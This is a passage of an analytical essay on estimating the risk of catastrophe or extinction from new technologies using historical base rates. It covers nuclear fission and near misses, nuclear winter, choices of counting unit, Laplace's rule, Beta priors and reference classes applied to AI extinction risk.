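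Ruttan also supplies much of the case against including fission. People had hoped for electricity "too cheap to meter" but never got it. In a lecture on the book, Ruttan said that utilities had assumed a reactor was "just another way to boil water", and that concerns about safety, health and the environment had halted the expansion of American nuclear power by the end of the 1970s. He saw no energy technology, including nuclear, that promised savings large enough to make electricity a leading source of growth again. Brauer, who reviewed the book in *Review article*, found the research behind it too casual to support its conclusions.

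Fission has four of the six characteristics that Bekar and colleagues require. It developed together with supporting technologies such as enrichment, and it started out crude. Its weapons transformed world politics, and reactors made later inventions possible, including nuclear submarines and many isotopes for medicine and industry. Fission lacks the other two characteristics. Power reactors have close substitutes, because coal, gas, water and wind can also generate electricity, and fission itself has a narrow range of uses. Electricity has a very wide range, but it is already on the list. Reactors also supply only about 10% of electricity in the scenarios in the Energy Transitions Commission's *The role of nuclear in clean power systems*, even after a significant expansion.

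Fission also hasn't spread the way its supporters expected. Construction in the West peaked in the 1980s. According to the Cato Institute's *Next nuclear renaissance*, an earlier predicted revival produced few orders, all of which went badly wrong. This history looks more like that of hydrogen fuel cells, which had promise but never became pervasive, than that of the electric motor.

On balance, fission does not belong on a list of general-purpose technologies. Nuclear weapons arguably meet the test about substitutes, since nothing else does what they do, but they have one purpose and no role in the rest of the economy. Fission could qualify only by combining the civilian uses of reactors with the lack of substitutes for weapons, and neither technology would qualify alone. Anyone who prefers Ruttan's looser standard can add fission, but would also need to add the space industries to be consistent,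 since they too are on his list and missing from the other.

### A twenty-fifth entry with an open outcome

At the extinction threshold, the decision changes almost nothing.

| Result | Without fission | With fission |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions | 0 in 24 | 0 in 25 |
| 95% upper bound | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| Laplace's rule | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident (direct cause) | 19 in 24 (79%) | 20 in 25 (80%) |

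Fission qualifies in the last row because of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. It does not qualify at the thresholds of 1% and 10% of humanity. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, less than 0.01% of the people then alive.

The larger problem is that the entry is censored, meaning its final outcome is still unknown, as with a patient who is alive when a medical trial ends. Fission has not caused extinction in 81 years, but the risk continues because nine countries together hold about 12,000 warheads. Printing is also still in use, but it poses no comparable threat.

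An unfinished case can be counted as a fraction of a catastrophe equal to the chance that it will end in one. If that chance is q, Laplace's rule for 25 technologies gives (1 + q)/27. Even a q of 8%, a fairly pessimistic forecast for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity this century, raises the result only from 3.7% to 4.0%. If such a war happened, the result would be 2/27, or 7.4%. A count of technologies is therefore a poor measure of nuclear risk, because it adds one trial for 81 years of nuclear danger, just as it does for a finished, harmless case.

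### Counting the years since 1945

Counting years makes better use of the record. No country used a nuclear weapon in war from 1946 through 2026. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7% a year, and the exact formula gives 3.6%. Laplace's rule gives a 1/83, or 1.2%, chance of use in the next year.

The chance that next year passes without anyone using a nuclear weapon is 82/83. If it does, the chance for the year after is 83/84, and so on up to 131/132 in the fiftieth year. Multiplying these fractions gives 82/132, or 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon within 50 years. Compounding a fixed 1.2% a year would give 45%, which is too high because each further year without use should lower the estimated rate.

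The calculation starts just after the two bombings, so it leaves out the only year of nuclear use. If 1945 is included, one year out of 82 saw nuclear use. The upper bound rises to 5.7% a year, Laplace's rule gives 2.4%, and the chance of use within 50 years rises from 38% to 61%. There is a decent argument for leaving 1945 out, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. Still, the estimate is rough, because including a single year changes it this much.

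### Use, large-scale war and extinction

"Nuclear use" could mean one small warhead fired at a warship. The conflict might end there, or the two sides might escalate until hundreds of cities were burning, and even then some people would probably survive. The pilot study in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) therefore asked forecasters and experts separately about the probability of nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

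Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, carried out the largest survey of this kind, with 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the public. The middle half of answers ran from 1% to 18.5% for the experts and from 0.15% to 2.3% for the superforecasters. The 2022 forecasting tournament had covered two worse outcomes.

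| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% (0.24% a year) | 1% (0.05% a year) |
| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% (0.11% a year) | 4% (0.05% a year) |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% (0.007% a year) | 0.074% (0.001% a year) |

If we take the medians in the table at face value, the tournament's experts thought that a nuclear war bad enough to kill a tenth of humanity would have about a 7% chance of killing everyone, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. Someone who used the 38% chance of nuclear use as the chance of extinction would overstate the experts' estimate of extinction risk many times over.

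The numbers are imprecise. Only 12 nuclear specialists answered the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' yearly rate is also the same in the first two rows, although the second outcome requires about 80 times as many deaths. The surveys had different panels and took place two years apart, but it is hard to see how both rates could be right.

Williams and colleagues also asked how people would revise their forecasts after a nuclear explosion that was not a test. A deliberate attack by 2030 would multiply the median expert's forecast by 4, from 5% to about 20%, and the median superforecaster's by 6.7. So most respondents thought that even a deliberate attack would probably not lead to 10 million deaths. An accidental explosion, in which safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without orders, would not change the median forecast in either group.

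The experts and superforecasters both considered nuclear use much less likely than a count of years alone suggests. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate attack by 2030 and a 1.3% chance of an "inadvertent" one, in which leaders launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. The superforecasters gave 0.5% and 0.1%. Laplace's rule, applied in early 2024 to the following six years, would have given about 7%. Respondents with low forecasts had reasons that a count leaves out, mainly that leaders expect retaliation and want to avoid it. They may be right, but earlier specialists were less confident. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within the next ten years, a period in which no attack occurred.

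### How close the near misses were

A clean record can include years that nearly went wrong. Four incidents come up again and again:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have doubted the story.
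- In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.
- In January 1995, Russian officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin to a rocket that turned out to be carrying Norwegian scientific instruments.

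People who find these incidents frightening stress how much depended on the judgment of a few tired officers. Sceptics reply that the checks worked. In 1979, radar and satellites showed within minutes that no missiles were coming. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the satellite's report. Even decision-makers in the same crisis can disagree about the danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American doves in 1962 favoured whatever would minimise the risk of nuclear catastrophe, even if another course might be more effective, while the hawks were readier to run that risk.

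The outcomes can't settle this dispute. If each of the four incidents had the same chance of ending in nuclear use, the fact that none did rules out only chances above 53%, by the usual 95% test. The outcomes are therefore compatible with a chance of either 5% or 25% per incident. With four incidents in 81 years, the first implies about 0.25% a year from this source alone, and the second implies 1.2%, which happens to match Laplace's rule. The number of incidents is also doubtful, since governments may have kept others secret, and alarms become famous partly because they make frightening stories.

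The median surveyed expert thought that nuclear-armed states could cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20% if each reviewed its own systems for ways a weapon might go off or be launched in error. It is reasonable to treat a near miss as evidence that the yearly risk is above zero, and to count the near miss as some fraction of an event. Estimating that fraction requires studying how the warning and command systems work.

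### Famine after a nuclear war

Whether a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity depends largely on how it affects the climate. In the 1980s, scientists warned of a "nuclear winter", in which burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and harvests fail around the world. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the effects of such scenarios on climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

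Either toll is far above the 830 million deaths that the 10% threshold now requires. The deaths would also come well within the five-year limit that excluded the epidemics in the Americas. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, describes cooling that begins within weeks and is worst two to three years after the war. Even the higher toll would leave some 3 billion people alive, so it falls short of extinction.

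The estimates depend on a chain of assumptions about how much of a city burns, how much soot the fires produce, how high it rises and how long it stays there. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed how severe the effects would be. Congress then commissioned an independent assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which covered four scenarios from a single detonation to large exchanges. The committee found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage, and recommended that research groups run their models side by side to find out why the results differ.

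According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. None of this shows that the famine estimates are too high. The committee did not assess radioactive fallout, which would add to the harm. A large nuclear war could plausibly pass the 10% threshold, but nobody can yet say how large it would have to be.

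### Mueller's history of failed alarms

The political scientist John Mueller draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear record. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) places the fear of AI in a long line of failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. A 1982 best-seller, *The Fate of the Earth*, told readers they would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and extinction. Neither abolition nor extinction happened, and the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired.

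Mueller (2018) has a good case against Morgenthau, who expressed no doubt in his prediction. Besides the absence of war, Mueller can point out that few states have or want nuclear weapons, though many people expected them to spread widely. Fewer nuclear-armed states means fewer pairs of enemies who might use the weapons on each other, so there is reason to expect a lower risk than people in the 1940s would have guessed.

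The essay's argument is much weaker against people who gave modest probabilities. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without it. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. The absence of nuclear use therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, and 1% a year is a frightening risk. Mueller does not discuss the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, which are the main evidence that the yearly risk was more than negligible.

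Mueller also chose his examples because they were warnings that failed. One was still partly right, since the next war after the prime minister's speech killed some 70 million people, though it did not end European civilisation. Warnings can also help to prevent what they predict. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which argues that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people seldom decide to do so without a warning.

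Mueller's strongest point is about forecasts like the 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. If everyone is still here in ten years, he writes, the forecasters can say they were 90% right. One such forecast can hardly be proved wrong, and the experts who put a nuclear attack at 20% in 2005 could likewise say they were 80% right. But ten quiet years would also do little to support a forecast of 0.1%, since they are 99.9% likely under that forecast and still 90% likely under the 10% one. This is a reason to distrust confident estimates of both high and low risk, but Mueller applies it only to the high ones.

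### Reporting results with and without fission

A compiler should judge fission by the same six characteristics as any other candidate. This leaves fission out of the main count, but the compiler should also give the result with fission added. For extinction, the two results are 0 in 24 and 0 in 25. The second should carry a date, such as "no extinction through 2026", because the outcome for fission is not yet known.

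When the threshold for catastrophe is set below extinction, the count needs a separate nuclear forecast alongside it that specifies the outcome and period, such as a 1% to 5% chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045. An argument should also treat fission consistently. An author who excludes it because it is not general-purpose can't then use the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that another technology turned out safe. An author who does use that evidence has to include the remaining risk.

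## Counting by technology, by year or by use

Nuclear fission counts as one trial if the unit is a technology, but as 81 trials if the unit is a year since 1945. The same choice of unit applies to every entry on the list of 24, and it can change the upper bound on extinction risk about fortyfold.

### Adding up the technology-years

A technology-year is one technology in use for one year. I date each technology from the middle of the range on the list. For recent entries where the list gives only a century, I start from a year when the technology was already in wide use, such as 1995 for the internet. By this count, people have been growing crops for about 10,500 years, writing for 5,300 and using the internet for 31. The total through 2026 is about 53,000 technology-years, and 92% of it comes from the seven oldest entries, from crops to iron. The total would be about 55,000 using the early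 end of each range, or about 51,000 using the late end.

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/53,000, or 0.0057% per technology-year. Over 50 years, this comes to 0.28%, compared with 11.7% from the count by technology.

If only the first 50 years of each technology count, 21 technologies contribute 50 years each, while the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology contribute about 31, 44 and 20. The total falls to about 1,150 technology-years, and the bound rises to 0.26% a year. Over 50 years that comes to 12.3%, almost the same as in the count by technology. The two results are close because, if n technologies each contribute L years, the yearly bound is 3/(nL), which adds up to about 3/n over L years, whatever the value of L.

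| Years counted per technology | Technology-years | Bound per year | Bound over a new technology's first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 1,150 | 0.26% | 12.3% |
| First 100 | 2,100 | 0.14% | 6.9% |
| First 500 | 6,600 | 0.045% | 2.2% |
| All | 53,000 | 0.0057% | 0.28% |

### Constant and early hazards

The rows differ because they make different assumptions about the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the probability of surviving to a given date as e^(−H), where H is the total hazard accumulated by then. When H is about 3, a clean record has a 5% chance, so a clean record limits the total hazard from all 24 technologies to about 3. But it does not show when in a technology's life the hazard occurred.

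If the hazard is constant, 3 catastrophes in 53,000 technology-years imply about a 0.3% chance of catastrophe for one technology over any 50 years. If the hazard instead ends 50 years after introduction, 3 catastrophes among 24 introductions imply a 12.5% chance for each technology over those 50 years.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom with a similar distinction. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as the risk of an asteroid impact does. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The economist Charles Jones has modelled risky inventions as Russian roulette, with each new technology as one pull of the trigger. On that model, humanity has pulled the trigger 24 times, and the thousands of years between pulls don't matter.

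The distinction also affects what people should do about a risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model of state risk, faster progress can improve the odds of survival by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels of technology, if safer levels lie ahead. If each invention instead carries a fixed step risk, making all the inventions sooner changes only when the danger comes.

The assumption of a constant hazard is hard to defend for this list because it counts a year of bronze-working in 2000 BC as a test of whether technology can kill everyone, although bronze had not reached most of humanity and could not have done so. More than half of the 53,000 technology-years come from crops, livestock and smelting.

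Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they report side effects per patient-year. In *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, Bender and Beckmann (2019) simulated 7,308 kinds of clinical trial in which the hazard rose or fell over time. They advise against comparing such rates between two groups if doctors followed one group for less than half as long as the other. On the list of technologies, the longest follow-up is about 500 times the shortest. The error can be large even in a one-year trial. In a hypothetical example in *The Number Needed to Treat*, a simple rate per patient-year implies that doctors must treat five patients for a year to prevent one case of liver failure. A method that accounts for when the failures occur gives 77 patients.

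An early hazard is more plausible but also has problems. Engineers often describe a machine's failure rate as a "bathtub curve". According to *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, the rate starts high because of faulty components and unforeseen design flaws, then levels off, and finally rises as parts wear out. But the early decline is not guaranteed, since reliability did not improve in 4 of the paper's 14 data sets.

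General-purpose technologies may not follow this curve, because they grow more powerful over time. The computers of 1950 could do far less damage than today's. If the hazard rises with a technology's power, its first decades are the safest, and even the 12% bound could be too low for later decades, which a record of young technologies doesn't cover.

### One outcome per calendar year

Extinction in 1970 would have ended the record of every technology at once. Each calendar year therefore has only one outcome, however many technologies people were using.

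Counting a clean year for each of them is legitimate if each technology carries a separate hazard of its own. The hazards then add up, and surviving the year is evidence about all of them. But the danger might come from technologies in combination, or from something outside them, such as rivalry between states. In that case the year is one trial. (Technologies with causes in common need a further correction.)

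There have been about 10,500 calendar years since farming began, which gives an upper bound of 0.029% a year, or 1.4% over 50 years. This is five times the bound per technology-year because, on average, about five of the 24 technologies were in use. The bound applies to the combined risk from all of them and assumes that this risk stayed constant while their number grew from one to 24.

### Cutting a year into months

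The rule of three gives nearly the same answer in years and in months. After 81 years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3.7% a year. Counted as 972 months, the same record gives a bound of 0.31% a month, which is also 3.7% a year. Laplace's rule doesn't have this property, because it starts from a prior.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If a decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a year is one trial, multiplying the chances of no earthquake in each of the next ten years gives an 11/21 chance of a quiet decade, and so a 48% chance of an earthquake. If a month is one trial, the chance of an earthquake for the same region is 49.8%.

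The uniform prior causes the difference. Before any data are collected, it implies that N trials in a row will pass without an earthquake with probability 1/(N + 1). The chance of a decade without an earthquake is thus 1/2 if the trial is a decade, 1/11 if it is a year and 1/121 if it is a month. People who use shorter trials therefore unknowingly assume that earthquakes are more common.

Sevilla and Erdil replace separate trials with a continuous process in which events arrive at an unknown rate λ. The chance of no events in a period T is then e^(−λT). They look for a prior that stays the same when someone changes the unit of time, and find that it must be proportional to 1/λ. After a clean record, that prior puts too much weight near zero to give an answer, so they add one imaginary event, which makes the prior flat. The chance of no events in a further period t is then

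∫e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Laplace's own rule approaches the same formula as the trials become shorter. For the earthquakes, T and t are both ten years, so the answer is 50% in any unit.

The formula changes once events have occurred. If S events occurred in a period of T years fixed in advance, the chance of none in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^(S + 1). If the period starts at the first event because nobody knows what happened earlier, the exponent is S, since a record chosen this way was certain to contain that event. This matters for catastrophes short of extinction, such as pandemics, where someone might start the count with the first great plague on record.

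The choice of rule matters less as the number of events grows. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 2010 and 2015. From those three, the new rule gives a 38% chance of no more in the following seven and a half years, and Laplace's rule in months gives 24%. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the new rule gives 44%, and Laplace's rule in years gives 39.5%.

With this repair, the size of the time unit no longer affects the estimate for technologies, but the choice of which years to include in T still does. If T includes all 53,000 technology-years, the chance that a given technology causes extinction within 50 years is 50/53,050, or 0.09%. Including only the first 50 years of each technology raises this to about 4%, close to the 3.8% per technology that Laplace's rule gives.

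The rule is also unreliable when the record is short. Applied to the internet alone, with 31 years without an extinction, it gives a 62% chance of extinction within the next 50 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and both warnings are relevant here.

### Trials that depend on growth

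A trial can be something other than a period of time. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. His estimates are now old, but his way of choosing a trial applies equally well to catastrophes.

He found the same fault in Laplace's rule. Counting from the start of AI research in 1956, the rule implied an 83% chance of success within ten years with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials. He proposes first setting the chance of success over a meaningful period, such as 10% over the first 20 years, and then calculating the chance per trial from that. Shorter trials then have smaller chances of success, so the length of a trial hardly changes the forecast.

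Davidson used three kinds of trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent working on AI, and a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop any one system. Counting percentage increases makes sense if each doubling of effort yields roughly as much progress as the one before. Steady exponential growth in an input produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more. His central estimate for success by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, but 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power, because he expected both inputs to grow quickly.

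For a technology whose danger depends on its scale, a similar unit is growth in that scale. If each 1% increase in computing power brings the same risk, five years of very rapid growth can contain more trials than several earlier decades. A long period without a catastrophe is then weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the risk were the same each year.

Davidson also thought that counting every year equally gave too much weight to centuries of slow change. If people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, equal counting would add almost 7,000 failed trials before 1956. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress in leading countries reduced this to 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively, with an average year since 1956 counting as one.

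If every calendar year since 5000 BC counts equally, the upper bound on the risk of extinction from all technologies together is about 2% over 50 years. Davidson's weights, with one trial for each year since 1956, reduce the record to about 210 to 290 trials and raise the bound to between 40% and 51%. He chose the weights to measure progress toward AI, and danger may have grown more slowly than that. Even so, a low bound from ancient history depends on treating ancient years as equal to modern ones.

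### Uses and devices

Counting by use gives the smallest rates. If five billion people each use the internet once a day, that makes about 1.8 trillion uses a year. After one year without extinction, the bound is less than 2 in a trillion per use.

Dividing the year into individual uses adds no information. The bound per use is tiny, but another year at the same level brings another 1.8 trillion uses, and the bound for that whole year is 95%, exactly what one clean trial gives.

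If trials are counted by use and use doubles every year, next year will always bring more uses than all previous years combined. The upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe next year therefore stays at about 95%, however long the record without one becomes. Under Davidson's percentage unit, each doubling counts as about 70 trials, so the bound falls as the years pass. Choosing either unit requires a reason to think that the danger grows with the number of uses or with the number of doublings.

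Counting by use works well for harms that can happen separately, such as plane crashes. Extinction could happen only once, and many of its possible causes would affect all uses at once. A billion copies of one program share the same flaws, so running them for a day is very different from testing a billion different programs.

### When exposure begins

Counting by year requires a starting date, and a technology can exist long before it is widely used. In the first 50 years after the steam engine was invented, a modest number of engines pumped water out of mines.

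The right starting date depends on how the harm would happen. An engineered virus could escape from the first laboratory that makes it, so exposure to that danger begins with the first experiment. A technology can damage the climate or a network that everyone relies on only after it is widely used, so exposure to those dangers begins later.

For a list of general-purpose technologies, exposure should be counted from when each technology came into wide use. Counting from invention adds early years in which a listed technology could not have had a disaster that got it banned, because a ban would have kept it off the list. Medical researchers use the term "immortal time" for a similar problem, follow-up in which a patient could not have had the outcome because of the study's design. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* explains that immortal time can arise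 when researchers select patients using information from after the start of follow-up.

The date when people recognised a technology's potential is a poor substitute, because it depends on their foresight, which has no obvious connection with danger. According to Bekar and colleagues, observers saw early that biotechnology and nanotechnology might become general-purpose, while the computer and the internet came as a surprise.

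The starting date matters most for the technologies with the shortest records. Biotechnology has a record of 53 years counting from the first recombinant DNA experiments in 1973, 44 from the first genetically engineered medicine in 1982, and 14 if the relevant danger began with CRISPR gene editing in 2012. These records give yearly bounds of about 6%, 7% and 21% from biotechnology alone. The internet has a record of 57 years counting from its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969, but only 31 from 1995.

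A compiler can count these technologies as partial trials. In a 50-year window, the internet's 31 years count as 0.62 of a trial and biotechnology's 44 as 0.88. This assumes that the hazard is spread evenly across the window; if it comes late, they should count for less. Dropping the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology leaves 21 technologies and raises the bound to 13.3%, so the bound from the whole list hardly depends on them. But an argument that rests mainly on the internet's safety has very little evidence. With 31 years without a catastrophe and a constant hazard, the bound over the next 50 years is 99%.

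### From assumption to number

The calculation should follow this order:

1. State how the hazard changes over time, and why. It may be constant, come mostly after introduction, or rise as the technology becomes more powerful. For AI, the usual fear is that systems will become dangerous when they become capable enough, which makes a constant hazard since the first farms a poor fit.
2. Choose the unit that follows from that assumption. A risk that comes with introduction calls for counting technologies. A constant risk that belongs to each technology separately calls for technology-years, and a risk from all of them together calls for calendar years. If the risk depends on growth, a trial should be a percentage increase in whatever drives it.
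3. Convert the result to the period of interest. For a constant yearly rate λ, the chance over t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For an estimate that should fall with each clean year, Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* shows how to multiply the updated chances of no event year by year. An early hazard stops adding up when its window closes.

A technology that comes into wide use in 2026 will have been in use for about 74 years by the end of 2100. If the hazard is constant, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 0.4%. If the hazard is confined to the first 50 years, the figure is about 12%, and extending the forecast beyond 2100 would not raise it. Neither figure applies if the hazard keeps rising, because the most dangerous years of the earlier technologies may still lie ahead.

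## Choosing a prior and pooling across kinds of technology

A record without extinctions is enough to set an upper bound on the rate, but estimating the rate also requires a prior. Laplace's rule, which gave 3.8% per technology, assumes a uniform prior that hardly anyone believes. Other priors give estimates from 0.04% to 11.4% for the same 24 technologies.

### Priors as imagined trials

Statisticians often choose a prior for a rate from the Beta family. Beta(a, b) describes someone whose beliefs are worth a + b imagined trials, of which a ended in catastrophe and b did not. Before any real trial, that person's estimate is a/(a + b). After k catastrophes in n real trials, the prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimate for the next trial is

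(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule is Beta(1, 1), which gives an estimate of 1/26, or 3.8%. The parameters a and b don't have to be whole numbers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives 0.5/25, or 2.0%.

Both of these priors start at 50%, but people with opinions about technology usually start elsewhere. Someone with a Beta(1, 99) prior starts at 1% and holds that view firmly, so 24 technologies without an extinction lower the estimate only to 1/124, or 0.8%. Beta(1, 3) and Beta(5, 15) priors both start at 25%, but the same record lowers the first to 1/28, or 3.6%, and the second to 5/44, or 11.4%. The estimates end up differing by a factor of three because the first prior carries the weight of only four trials and the second the weight of twenty, nearly as many as the 24 in the record.

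The strength of a prior therefore matters as much as its mean, for low estimates as well as high ones. Beta(0.01, 0.99) also has a mean of 1%, but it is worth only one trial, and 24 technologies without a catastrophe reduce the mean to 0.04%, a twentieth of what Beta(1, 99) gives. Someone with this prior is almost sure that the rate is tiny but sees a small chance that it is close to 100%, and the first few harmless technologies nearly eliminate that chance.

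An estimate of 1% therefore gives only one of the two numbers needed to specify a prior. One can find the other, a + b, by asking how many technologies in a row would have to turn out harmless before the person's estimate halved.

### Why neutral priors conflict

Many analysts use a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to keep their opinions out of the calculation. Several such priors exist because a prior that is flat on one scale can be far from flat on another. As *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains, the uniform prior is flat for the rate itself, Jeffreys' prior for the arcsine of a rescaled rate, and Haldane's for the logarithm of the odds. Haldane's prior gives the range from 0.01% to 0.1% about as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, while the uniform prior gives it a hundredth as much.

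Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing priors whose result didn't depend on the scale. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), such priors can serve as a common reference when information is missing, as long as they aren't taken to represent ignorance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. That agreement is convenient, but it is no reason to think that technologies are as likely as not to be deadly.

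The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues show that it matters a great deal when no event has occurred. They tried every prior of the form Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1, a range that includes both the uniform prior and Jeffreys'. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper credible bound on the rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, and after twenty it can be as high as 13.3%. An analysis can't be called objective if its result depends this much on which neutral prior is chosen. These priors are also unrealistic, because they are symmetric and so put half the probability on rates above 50%.

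They advise being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating what is known, putting it into the prior, and reporting the whole resulting distribution. For the new contrast agent that 167 patients received without a serious reaction, they start from the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times that. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. After the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

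The advice is sound, but the example shows that an openly stated prior can still have unexpected implications. Because *a* was tiny, the estimate fell to a seventh of the old agent's risk after a record that the old agent would usually have matched. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior implies a better than even chance that the risk is below one in 100 million, which few doctors would have said if asked. A prior with the same mean but *a* = 1 would have given an estimate of 0.12%. Anyone who states a prior should therefore check what it implies beyond the two or three judgments that went into it.

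A different kind of prior suits people who think technology may be unable to cause extinction. Under any Beta prior with a > 0, no clean record, however long, can make it probable that the rate is exactly zero. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes Jeffreys' remedy, which puts a lump of probability on a rate of zero ("never") and another on a rate of one ("always"). With a quarter on each and the rest spread evenly between them, 24 clean technologies raise the probability of "never" to 25/27, or 93%, and the estimated chance that the next technology causes extinction falls to 0.3%. The paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc. Much of the 93% comes from the size of the lump on "never", so anyone using this prior needs a reason to think that one law applies to every technology from the wheel to AI.

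### Three counts of threatening inventions

The fullest attempt to apply such a prior to AI is Freitas-Groff's 2023 essay, which won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's AI contest. His formula, 1/(2 + 2n), equals 0.5/(n + 1), the estimate from Jeffreys' prior after n cases without a catastrophe.

He counted threatening inventions both individually and by category. He also worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to infer how many past technologies would have seemed dangerous to him. The table shows the number of cases that his ten-year figures imply. The 99% confidence bounds equal 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

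| What he counted | Implied cases | Estimate, first 10 years | 99% bound | Estimate, first 50 years | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 10 | 4.5% | 36.9% | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Individual inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Number inferred from emerging technologies | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The 50-year figures are slightly higher because they rest on fewer cases, presumably because some of the inventions are less than 50 years old.

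His class is more relevant to AI than the list of 24 because it consists of inventions that once looked threatening. The wheel and lean production are weak evidence about a technology that people fear. The drawback, which he acknowledges, is that a person today has to decide what would have looked threatening in the past. He adds that the estimates depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed human extinction. With a uniform prior, the ten-year estimates would have been 8.3%, 1.1% and 10.5%, roughly double. He also expects his figures to be too high, partly because they start from 50%.

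The prior matters much less in another calculation in the same essay, which estimates the chance that an invention transforms the world. Some inventions have done so, and the half event added by the Jeffreys prior has less effect when the record contains real events. The estimate was 19.5% within ten years for inventions that might have seemed transformative and 1.4% for historic inventions in general, so the definition of the class still changes the result fourteenfold.

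Past inventions had little influence on his overall figures. He gave the most weight to what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared, and the next most to other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. His 50-year averages for the classes were as follows.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions caused by newly capable species | 6.7% | 0% to 67% |
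| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0% to 0.056% |
| Past threatening inventions | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | almost 0% to 58.5% |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0% to 0.1% |

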